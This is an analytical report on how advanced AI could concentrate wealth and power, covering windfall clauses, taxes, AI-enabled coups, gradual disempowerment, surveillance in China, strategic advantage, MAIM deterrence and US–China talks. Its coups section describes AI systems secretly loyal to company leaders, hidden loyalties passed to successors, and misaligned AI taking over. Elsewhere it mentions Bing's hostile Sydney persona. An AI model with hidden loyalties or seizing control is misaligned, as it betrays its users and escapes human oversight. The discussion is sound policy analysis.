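Company directors have a duty to shareholders, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law would let them sign a windfall clause because the expected cost is low. A 1% chance of owing $100 billion in 20 years, discounted at 10% a year, costs about $150 million today. An earlier version of the proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), compares this to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Courts would judge both promises by what they were worth when the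 company made them. Investors had valued Facebook at $100 million earlier that year, and the options later earned Zuckerberg more than $5.3 billion.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies whether the Clause could also make competition between AI developers less dangerous. In the 2013 race model, a team that expected to share in a rival's success would have lower enmity, so the leader could be more careful.

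The schedule's main weakness is that it applies to each company separately. If ten companies each earned 0.9% of world output, their combined profits would be 9% of world output, but their combined donations would be only 0.08%. The Clause would raise very little if AI profits were enormous but spread over several companies, or if they went to chip designers that hadn't signed.

Enforcement is also doubtful. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company this rich might find loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. *England & Wales & Windfalls* belongs to a series on whether the Clause would hold up in seven common-law jurisdictions, but its author shelved the project in 2023. OpenAI's history is discouraging. The company once capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, which O'Keefe and colleagues list as a variant of the Clause. In 2025 it dropped the cap and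 gave its non-profit foundation a stake of about 26%.

Investors may prefer companies that haven't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the donation in non-voting shares, so that companies could still offer new investors a prior claim on windfall profits. This only partly solves the problem, because investors will pay less for shares if they expect a large part of the profits to go elsewhere.

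The promise also becomes harder to obtain as a company's success becomes more likely. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). A company certain to earn $1.2 trillion a year, where the 20% rate begins, would be worth many times that. Investors therefore seem to think a windfall is unlikely or distant, so signing might still be fairly cheap.

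### Taxes, public funds and shares for everyone

A capital tax doesn't depend on companies' goodwill, and it would raise more money as capital's share of national income grew. A 20% tax on capital income would raise 8% of national income when that share is 40%, and about 17% when it is 87%. These figures assume that the tax doesn't make investors leave or save less.

Automation would make it easier for them to leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that with returns of 5% a year, that country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. With returns of 100%, this would take no more than a year.

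Large countries have forced tax havens to cooperate before. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. It would be harder to force a haven full of robot factories to cooperate, because its economy might soon outgrow those of the countries threatening it. Governments can pass a capital tax after the profits appear, but they should agree on how to enforce it while tax havens are still small.

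A public fund that owns shares from the start avoids the problem of collecting the money. Alaska has long paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. A national fund that held shares across the economy would pay out more if AI raised profits and lowered wages, so it would work as insurance. The fund would have to buy early, because share prices rise as investors come to expect the profits. Someone would also have to pay for the shares, and a later government could spend the fund on something else.

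Companies can donate shares too. According to Kahawatungu, Anthropic promises in its prospectus to give 5% of its shares to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". Leaving aside taxes and later share issues, a 5% stake is worth more than the Windfall Clause until a company's profits reach about 1.3% of world output. The stake also doesn't depend on the company keeping a promise decades later. But Anthropic doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, so for now the fund could raise money only by selling or borrowing against its shares.

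Governments could instead give shares directly to individuals or help them buy some. Trammell and Patel suggest a "baby bonus", larger subsidies for small inheritances, and rules that make it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. Courts already protect private property, so a later government might find these shares harder to take than a public fund. But someone who sold her shares after losing her job might never earn enough to buy them back, so Trammell and Patel consider limiting how much people can withdraw each year. People would also need to get the shares before wages fell, while they could still save.

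Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control. Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share.

National taxes, funds and share schemes would mainly help the citizens of countries where AI companies are based or capital is plentiful. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a trust that would hold donated assets for all of humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest people first. It would need very large donations to make much difference. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% of Anthropic is worth $75 billion, or about $9 for each person alive. Larger sums would probably require the United States and other AI-producing countries to share their tax revenue with people who can't vote there, such as call-centre workers in Manila.

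## How advanced AI could concentrate power within a country

Taxing AI profits and sharing them out would require a government that still answers to its citizens. Governments answer to citizens partly because of elections and courts, and partly because they can't function without people's work. A ruler needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions, workers to keep the economy going and taxpayers to fund the state. Any of these people can refuse, and too few may obey a ruler who asks for too much.

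In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got inside anyway and voted against the decree within hours. One general later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not followed the order. Armed robots that obeyed only the president might have carried it out.

AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would weaken or remove this limit, which is why Dafoe's list of catastrophes includes robust totalitarianism. A small group might use such AI to seize power suddenly. Over many years, people might also lose their influence without anyone planning it.

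### Coups that need few people

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI more capable than people could let a tiny group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. They worry mainly about three developments.

A head of state could use advanced AI to concentrate power by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. He would then need nobody's support, and alignment would not prevent this.

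The leaders of an AI company could also train its systems to be secretly loyal to them while appearing to serve the customer. If the army bought these systems, the company's leaders might have more control over them than the generals did. AI systems will probably help build their successors, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next.

The remaining worry is that if one AI project gets far ahead, a few of its managers or the officials who oversee it could be the only people with AI that surpasses humans at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. An intelligence explosion would make this more likely, because it could turn a lead of a few months into a very large difference in ability.

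Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards for each danger. All of them have weak points.

| Danger | Safeguard | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | Rules that government and military AI must obey the law and never help with a coup | Whoever controls the system may be able to retrain it |
| Secret loyalty | Independent audits, and several suppliers for critical systems | Auditors can't test every situation that might trigger a hidden instruction |
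| Exclusive access | Sharing the most capable AI with other institutions, and closer oversight of AI projects | More people gain access to dangerous capabilities |

Most of these safeguards are familiar ways of dividing power, applied to software. For example, a law could require officials from two separate institutions to approve any change to the instructions of military AI. The law would have to be in place before the army came to depend on these systems, because a leader who already controlled them could refuse to comply. Outsiders have little power to enforce voluntary promises, such as the White House accord of September 2026.

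Rules against coups are also hard to write. After a disputed election, two people may each claim to be president. AI that always obeys the person in office would favour the incumbent, while AI that refuses any order it considers unconstitutional would in effect choose the winner. Designers could tell the AI to follow the courts, but then control of the courts would become more valuable to anyone planning a coup.

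A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people plotting a coup would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. A human coup could therefore make it much easier for misaligned AI to take over. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but probably not those who believed their rivals were about to act first.

Much also depends on when AI can do physical work. An army with few autonomous weapons still needs soldiers to occupy buildings and arrest people, so AI that was superhuman only at computer work would have to persuade, deceive or pay those soldiers. The sudden route becomes more plausible as armed forces automate.

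### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to take power and each one did the job its users gave it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work, so they usually have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. In the researchers' view, this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

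Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP. Farmers grow coffee because consumers will pay for it, and consumers can pay mainly because they work. If AI does the work, more of the spending could come from automated companies that buy chips, electricity and data. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would also have less reason to train for jobs that AI was about to take, which would make further automation easier.

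People might still be richer than they are now, through dividends or government payments, but have less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, automated companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford some necessities.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them with readers, so ideas may increasingly spread because AI systems reproduce them easily. In a small example from early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted an emotional and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their writing entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies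 can now slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

Sydney did little damage, but this change in how ideas spread could affect politics. People who get their news, advice and friendship from AI may find it harder to organise with one another. AI could also discover what makes a conspiracy theory or an extreme ideology persuasive before the public learns to resist it.

Governments had reason to build schools and extend political rights when they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues say investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies about two generations later. A government that could use AI to produce wealth, keep order and draft laws would have less reason to make such concessions. Elections might continue while ministers relied on AI to work out what the law was and how to change it. Citizens would find it hard to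 challenge rules they could understand only by using AI themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society would protect people from the others. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, they argue that the problem would move from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments have less power over the government, and it has more power over them. Officials who regulate AI-made culture to protect the public likewise gain influence over what the public thinks. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

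The argument is weaker in claiming that people who lose their economic value would also lose political power. Retired people do little paid work, but in most rich democracies they receive large public pensions, partly because they vote. So votes can protect people whose work the economy doesn't need. But no democracy has ever had to rely on votes alone. Today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire, and the police and soldiers who uphold the law have parents who are retired or will be.

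*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says such accounts also assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment, for example, might break that pattern by causing a financial crisis that stops the building of data centres, or by bringing in a government that bans automation in some occupations. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country that holds back risks falling behind its competitors, and that companies would use their wealth to resist such bans.

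Much therefore depends on whether people notice the change while they can still act. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

It is also unclear who would end up with power. If AI kept following instructions, its owners might keep their influence long after everyone else had lost theirs, in which case the slow route would also lead to rule by a small group. If owners had to hand over more and more decisions to AI to stay competitive, they might eventually lose control as well.

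### How far AI income resembles oil income

The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* develops the argument about the state by comparing AI with oil. A rentier state gets much of its revenue from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its citizens, so its rulers gain less from educating people or helping them start businesses. They can also use the resource revenue to buy the loyalty of generals and rich families. The series argues that AI would give governments and companies a similar reason to neglect ordinary people.

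Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 20% of capital income. If workers receive $60 of every $100 of national income, they pay $18 in tax and owners pay $8, so workers supply 69% of the revenue. If workers receive $13, they pay $3.90 and owners pay $17.40. The government still raises $21.30, but workers supply only 18% of it.

History offers some evidence on whether rulers respond to such a change by ignoring citizens, but political scientists disagree about the evidence from oil. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. But oil-rich countries may be undemocratic for other reasons, such as their history or their neighbours. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by studying changes within each country over time. They did not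 find that dependence on oil or minerals undermines democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data, which reach as far back as 1800. The published version concludes that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. It attributes the change to governments in developing countries, which in the 1970s captured oil profits that had previously gone to foreign-owned companies.

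If that explanation is right, a resource frees rulers from depending on their citizens only when the rulers control the income from it. Most AI income currently goes to private companies. A government that owned those companies or taxed them heavily could come to resemble a rentier state. Otherwise, the companies' owners would gain that independence, and politicians might depend on them for money, information and computing power.

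The effect of the money also depends on what a country was like before it arrived. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and its people have shared in the wealth through a public fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion. Results have also varied among autocracies. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, whereas infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

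The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain such differences by the threat of revolt, which can push oil-rich autocrats to spend on their people. AI could make that threat less effective by helping the police find organisers before a protest begins. Advanced AI could also weaken two other protections: oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, and rulers who expect the oil to run out have a reason to develop other industries.

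In other respects AI is a less secure source of income than oil. An oil field keeps its value when a neighbour finds another, unless the oil price falls sharply, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead as rivals release better and cheaper models. If competition pushes prices down, AI may not provide a large, dependable income for either the company or the government. The comparison with oil therefore fits best where one or two suppliers stay dominant and their income is controlled by a government that is already weakly accountable.

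### Facial recognition and protest in China

Governments can already use much less capable AI to control their citizens. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works by combining news data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts.

Local police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The estimate was 0.35 to 0.38 when Beraja and colleagues used only the variation in unrest that they could predict from the weather.

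It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, because local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether an area has unrest when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They tested whether weather that usually favours unrest had a smaller effect where the police already owned more AI.

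An extra standard deviation of police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects better-run local governments buying more technology.

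The size of the effect is uncertain. The simplest estimate is borderline statistically significant, and its margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Estimates that also account for local income, population and government revenue are slightly more certain.

Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This is a small, early example of software replacing people who might refuse an order, though the police still needed staff to analyse its output.

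The contracts also helped the AI industry. Two years after winning its first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The police contracts thus helped fund better AI, which the state could use for more repression.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their data end before chatbots and AI agents became common. Newer systems can read messages and reports, not just match faces, so they could plausibly do more of the work that once required informers and analysts. We can't infer from the study how large that additional effect would be, or whether courts elsewhere would let the police use AI in this way.

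### How AI could strengthen citizens and courts

New technology has often helped people who oppose their governments. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which social media and other communication technologies supported protest movements. AI can also help citizens check up on officials. In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie that searched the expense claims of members of Congress for suspicious spending and published what it found.

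More capable AI could do this on a larger scale. Someone who can't afford a lawyer could use AI to find out whether an official had broken the law and to draft an appeal. A small parliamentary staff could examine a budget of several thousand pages overnight. Judges could use AI to clear a backlog of cases, so that a government couldn't win by delaying them.

AI might restrain rulers better than people do. Human soldiers and officials often obey illegal orders because they fear for their jobs or families. AI would not have these fears. If it recorded every order and refused the illegal ones, an army that relied on it could be harder to use in a coup than today's armies. But this works only if the ruler can't change the AI's instructions or switch to another system.

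Citizens would also need rights that software can't provide. Evidence of corruption is of little use if no newspaper can publish it and no court will hear the case. A government could also outspend its opponents. It might run millions of copies of a model to read everyone's messages, while an opposition group could afford ten.

### Few hands or many

Giving more people access to the best AI would help with that imbalance, but it would also spread dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model could help its users to build a biological weapon, and each holder of the unrestricted version had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it each year. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

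1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is 1% with one holder, almost 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

Dividing control of an army's AI among several institutions makes a coup less likely, because any of them can refuse to take part. If a plotter needed every institution's help, and each had an independent 10% chance of agreeing, the chance of getting it would be 10% with one institution and 0.1% with three. But the institutions might not be independent if they all used the same company's model, since one hidden instruction could affect them all. This is a good reason for governments to buy from several suppliers.

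Whether to restrict a capability depends on whether one holder could do irreparable harm before anyone else could respond. This favours restricting AI help with pathogens but spreading tools for legal research or auditing. Hacking is a harder case because the skills that let an attacker break into a hospital's network also let the hospital find its weaknesses first. Developers could give defenders access before other users, but someone would have to decide who counts as a defender.

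Having access to AI is also different from controlling it. A company can let millions of people use a model and still be able to cut off a newspaper or an opposition party during a crisis. If it published the model's weights, it would lose that power, but it could never take back any dangerous capabilities the model had. A possible compromise is to give courts, legislators and auditors a legal right to use the most capable models in secure facilities, so that the company couldn't cut them off by itself.

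Having many independent AI companies makes a coup less likely, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition between them also gradually pushes people out of decisions. An authority strong enough to slow that competition would be a tempting target for anyone seeking power, and its own leaders might misuse it. The safest number of AI developers may therefore depend on whether a coup or the gradual loss of human influence is the greater danger.

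*The Intelligence Curse* proposes using technology to reduce the conflict between safety and wide access to AI. If societies became better at preventing catastrophes, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and making vaccines faster, they could let more people use powerful AI safely. The essays also favour tools that make people more useful instead of replacing them, so that governments and companies would still need them. The first idea looks more durable than the second. Making vaccines faster would remain useful however capable AI became. But a tool that helps a worker this year may do the whole job a few years later, and companies would then save money by removing the worker.

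## How advanced AI could change relations between states

A country whose government still answers to its citizens could lose its independence to a foreign state with much better AI. No world government would protect it, so it would have to rely on its own strength, its allies, or its rivals' fear of the damage they would suffer in a war. According to Dafoe, AI could upset these protections by changing how safe a state's nuclear weapons are from a first strike, whether attack is easier than defence, how fast a crisis escalates, and how well states can predict who will be stronger in future.

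### What AI could change in the military balance

Software that could find hidden submarines would do little to weaken nuclear deterrence unless it were almost perfect. Suppose a state keeps ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has an independent chance *p* of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is *p*¹⁰, which is 0.1% when *p* is 50%, 35% when it is 90%, and 90% when it is 99%. In practice the chances may not be independent, because a single advance in sensors could expose the whole fleet at once.

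*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that AI might make missile defences good enough to stop the weapons that survived a first strike. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate could build more submarines. It could also plan to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

AI could shift the balance between attack and defence in either direction. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The model's skill at finding software flaws would also help defenders repair them. A phone maker can send out a repair within days, while a power company may need months to update old equipment. The same model could therefore favour defence in one industry and attack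 in another.

AI may also speed up crises. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. If one side can respond to a warning in two minutes, a rival that takes twenty minutes to check its information may lose the chance to respond. Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone sets clear limits. This danger is plausible, but he says researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war.

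Advanced AI could also make the outcome of a war harder to predict. States often avoid war because both sides have a fair idea of who would win, and they settle their disputes accordingly. They can count a rival's ships and factories, but it is much harder to judge what its unreleased AI can do, or what it will be able to do in two years. Dafoe thinks that even the belief that AI has great military potential could lead governments to take control of its development and spend heavily on a race. That could happen even if the weapons they feared never arrived.

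### Decisive strategic advantage

In the most extreme case, one state or company would gain a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination, which Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom's argument depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races between great powers, the follower was usually months or a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. If the transition to superintelligence took only a few weeks, the leader would finish before a rival four months behind had started. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at almost the same time. For transitions lasting months or years, Bostrom thought either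 outcome was possible.

A decisive advantage therefore requires a large lead, fast progress and slow copying. The leader must also be able to use its superiority against states that don't want to submit.

In 2026 the United States appears to have a modest lead over China in AI. In January the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. President Trump said in September that the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but this was a political claim rather than a measurement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, takes a view closer to Epoch's. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States has an advantage but that China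 is close enough to believe it can catch up. These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but kept secret, so the actual gap may be larger or smaller.

The value of a seven-month lead depends on the speed of progress. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every *d* months, a leader seven months ahead has 2^(7/*d*) times its rival's ability.

| Ability doubles every | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
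|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

METR found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is some evidence of acceleration but far from an explosion. Even a doubling would matter if only American companies sped up. In one year they would make two years of progress at the old pace while Chinese companies made one, so a seven-month gap would grow to the equivalent of 19 months. But Chinese developers can also use AI in their research, so they would probably speed up too.

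Some parts of AI are faster to copy than others. A spy can steal a model's weights in a single operation, and developers can train a model on the answers of a rival's product. TAG24 reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Withholding a model from the public makes it harder to train on its answers, but doesn't stop an insider from stealing the weights.

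Chips are harder to copy than AI models. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China's chip industry was "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in making American export controls look effective. If he is right, China could steal a model but still not be able to run as many copies of it as the United States could. That would be a serious handicap if military or economic power came to depend on millions of AI agents working at once.

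The possibility with the least evidence is that a state could use its lead in AI to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance might have drones or cyberweapons that could defeat its rivals in most conflicts, but it would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. Only a strategic monopoly would remove that fear. Even between 1945 and 1949, when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, it did not use them to force the Soviet Union to submit. A superintelligent system might quickly design the weapons needed for a strategic monopoly, but people or robots would still have to build and test them, and rivals might notice.

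On this evidence, no state has a decisive strategic advantage in late 2026. The argument that a state could gain one depends mainly on a future acceleration much larger than the one METR reported. But governments also act on what they expect, and a rival might not wait to see whether that acceleration comes.

### How fear of a lead could start a war

Simple numbers show when a state that expects to be much weaker later would gain by attacking now. Consider two equally strong states that divide something worth 100 units through peaceful bargaining, so that each gets 50. One of them thinks there is a chance *q* that the other will soon make an AI breakthrough, after which it would get only 10. If it waits, it can expect:

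50(1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 50 − 40*q*

If the state acts now and stops the breakthrough, it keeps its 50 units minus whatever it loses by acting. It gains from acting whenever that loss is less than 40*q*.

| Cost of stopping the rival | Acting pays if the chance of a breakthrough is above |
|---|---|
| 5 (successful sabotage) | 12.5% |
| 15 (a limited war) | 37.5% |
| 45 (a war with nuclear retaliation) | Never |

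A government that wrongly puts the chance at 50% has the same reason to start a limited war as one with good evidence for that figure. The table also shows how two of the changes on Dafoe's list could combine. If AI let a state destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, the loss from attacking might fall from 45 to 15 at the same time as the fear of being overtaken made an attack more tempting.

Both sides would do better if the advancing state promised its rival 40 units after the breakthrough, which is more than the rival could get from a limited war. But nothing would make the advancing state keep its promise once it was much stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. An agreement might work if it prevented the shift in power, or if inspectors could confirm that no breakthrough was coming.

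Leaders have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. These cases suggest that fear of a rival's rise can make extreme measures seem reasonable to careful people, but also that governments can consider such measures and reject them.

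### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think this fear could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The rival could lose control of it, which would endanger every other state, or keep control and use it against them. They also think a large AI project is relatively easy to disrupt, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. If every major power knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, and this should deter them from trying.

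*Superintelligence Strategy* says that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI states. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states tell one another clearly how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres away from cities and allow some transparency into what those centres do. The wider strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening each state's own economy and armed forces.

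The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. Under mutual assured destruction, a state is fairly safe as long as it doesn't attack, and everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. MAIM requires a state to act earlier, on its judgement of what a rival's research will lead to, so it resembles a threat of preventive attack more than a threat of retaliation. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, and two colleagues criticised the analogy soon after the paper came out in 2025.

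One difficulty is that rival AI projects are hard to observe. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has called this an observability problem. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, it surprised many investors and politicians in the United States, even though DeepSeek was a known company that published its research. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest transparency and intelligence gathering as remedies. But they also list surveillance of rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, which have no final technical solution and need constant adaptation.

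Even a state that could see everything a rival's AI developers were doing would have to decide when to act. There is no obvious line between using AI to help programmers and letting it run most of a laboratory's research, so a developer could move from one to the other in many small steps, none of which seemed worth a confrontation. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree on an escalation ladder, so that each side knows which actions will bring which response. That would help, but states would first have to agree on what to measure. If they could do so and check the results, they might be able to limit the dangerous research by treaty, without needing to threaten sabotage.

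Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. A nuclear power might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war, or mistake a cyberattack for the start of a larger one. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote places partly for this reason, since an attack there would kill fewer people. But that might also make an attack more tempting. In the example above, if a state loses 5 instead of 15 by stopping a rival, the suspicion it needs before attacking falls from 37.5% to 12.5%. Reducing the attacker's loss therefore strengthens deterrence but also makes a mistaken attack more likely.

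A state that expected sabotage would also have reason to hide its projects or spread them over many sites, which would make them harder for rivals to monitor. It could still restart a damaged project, so rivals might have to attack repeatedly.

The most general reply to these objections is that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that voluntary pauses by companies can't remove the competition between governments, so it is better to make the threats predictable. Hendrycks has since defended deterrence as the best available option. He and his co-authors argue persuasively that a bid for AI dominance would be dangerous for the state that made it. Their case that the resulting stand-off would be stable is weaker, because stability depends on information and agreements that don't yet exist. Their aim of keeping the Western world at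 the forefront of AI could also make agreement harder, since China might reasonably ask whether a system designed with that goal would restrain both sides equally.

### Power from wide use of AI

MAIM is based on the assumption that a breakthrough in a few laboratories would be decisive. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, focus instead on how national power would be affected by the use of AI for thousands of tasks in business, government, education and the armed forces. They expect AI to divide countries into stronger and weaker ones, though perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim.

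On this view, a country with the best model can still fall behind. If its AI makes work 50% more productive but people use it in only a fifth of the economy, output rises by about 10%. If another country's slightly older AI makes work 40% more productive and people use it in half of the economy, output rises by about 20%. Schools, reliable electricity and competent managers may matter more than a seven-month lead in AI.

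The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, makes a historical case for this idea. He argues that the United States overtook its rivals in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries mainly because it trained many engineers and spread new machinery through its industries. Germany made more of the important discoveries in chemistry but gained less from the period overall.

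Mazarr and Agachi criticize American policy for concentrating on the technology. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out many steps to preserve the country's advantages in AI, but Mazarr and Agachi think a comprehensive national strategy needs more. They describe six model strategies and recommend starting with "no-regret" steps, which would be useful under any of the six.

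If national power comes mostly from wide use of AI, a preventive attack makes less sense, because power would shift gradually, with no single project to sabotage and no deadline for acting. The American and Chinese governments could also share methods for testing AI without giving away what made their countries strong.

The two views may each be right about different periods. Slow adoption could decide which countries prosper over the next decade, while an intelligence explosion inside one company could still upset the balance of power in months. Hendrycks and colleagues also include economic and military adoption in their strategy. In practice, the two sides disagree about what to do first, and the answer depends on whether AI research will speed up much more than the rest of the economy.

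### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, which have the most capable AI developers, have been trying to talk about the risks of advanced AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden authorised the effort at a meeting near San Francisco, but the first talks, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. American officials wanted to discuss AI that might escape human control, but Chinese officials treated the subject as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap.

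In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi reached an agreement about AI and nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. TAG24 describes a narrower promise, that people must control the decision to fire. Under the narrower promise, AI could still analyse the warnings on which that decision was based.

The second Trump administration showed little interest in the subject until Mythos alarmed the US and Chinese governments in 2026. In May Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Bessent said one aim was to keep non-state groups from getting the most capable models. That goal is an easier place to begin than military competition, because neither government wants terrorists to have such models.

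Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first session in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump and Xi announced the dialogue after Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It includes an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

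China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), gives the same two elements but calls the subject artificial intelligence. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American change of term, according to *AI合作机制偏美方思路*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

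The governments differed more on what the dialogue was for. China had long called for broad international rules, while Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation". When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether a two-country arrangement about safety incidents was closer to American ideas, its spokesman said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to talk directly to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

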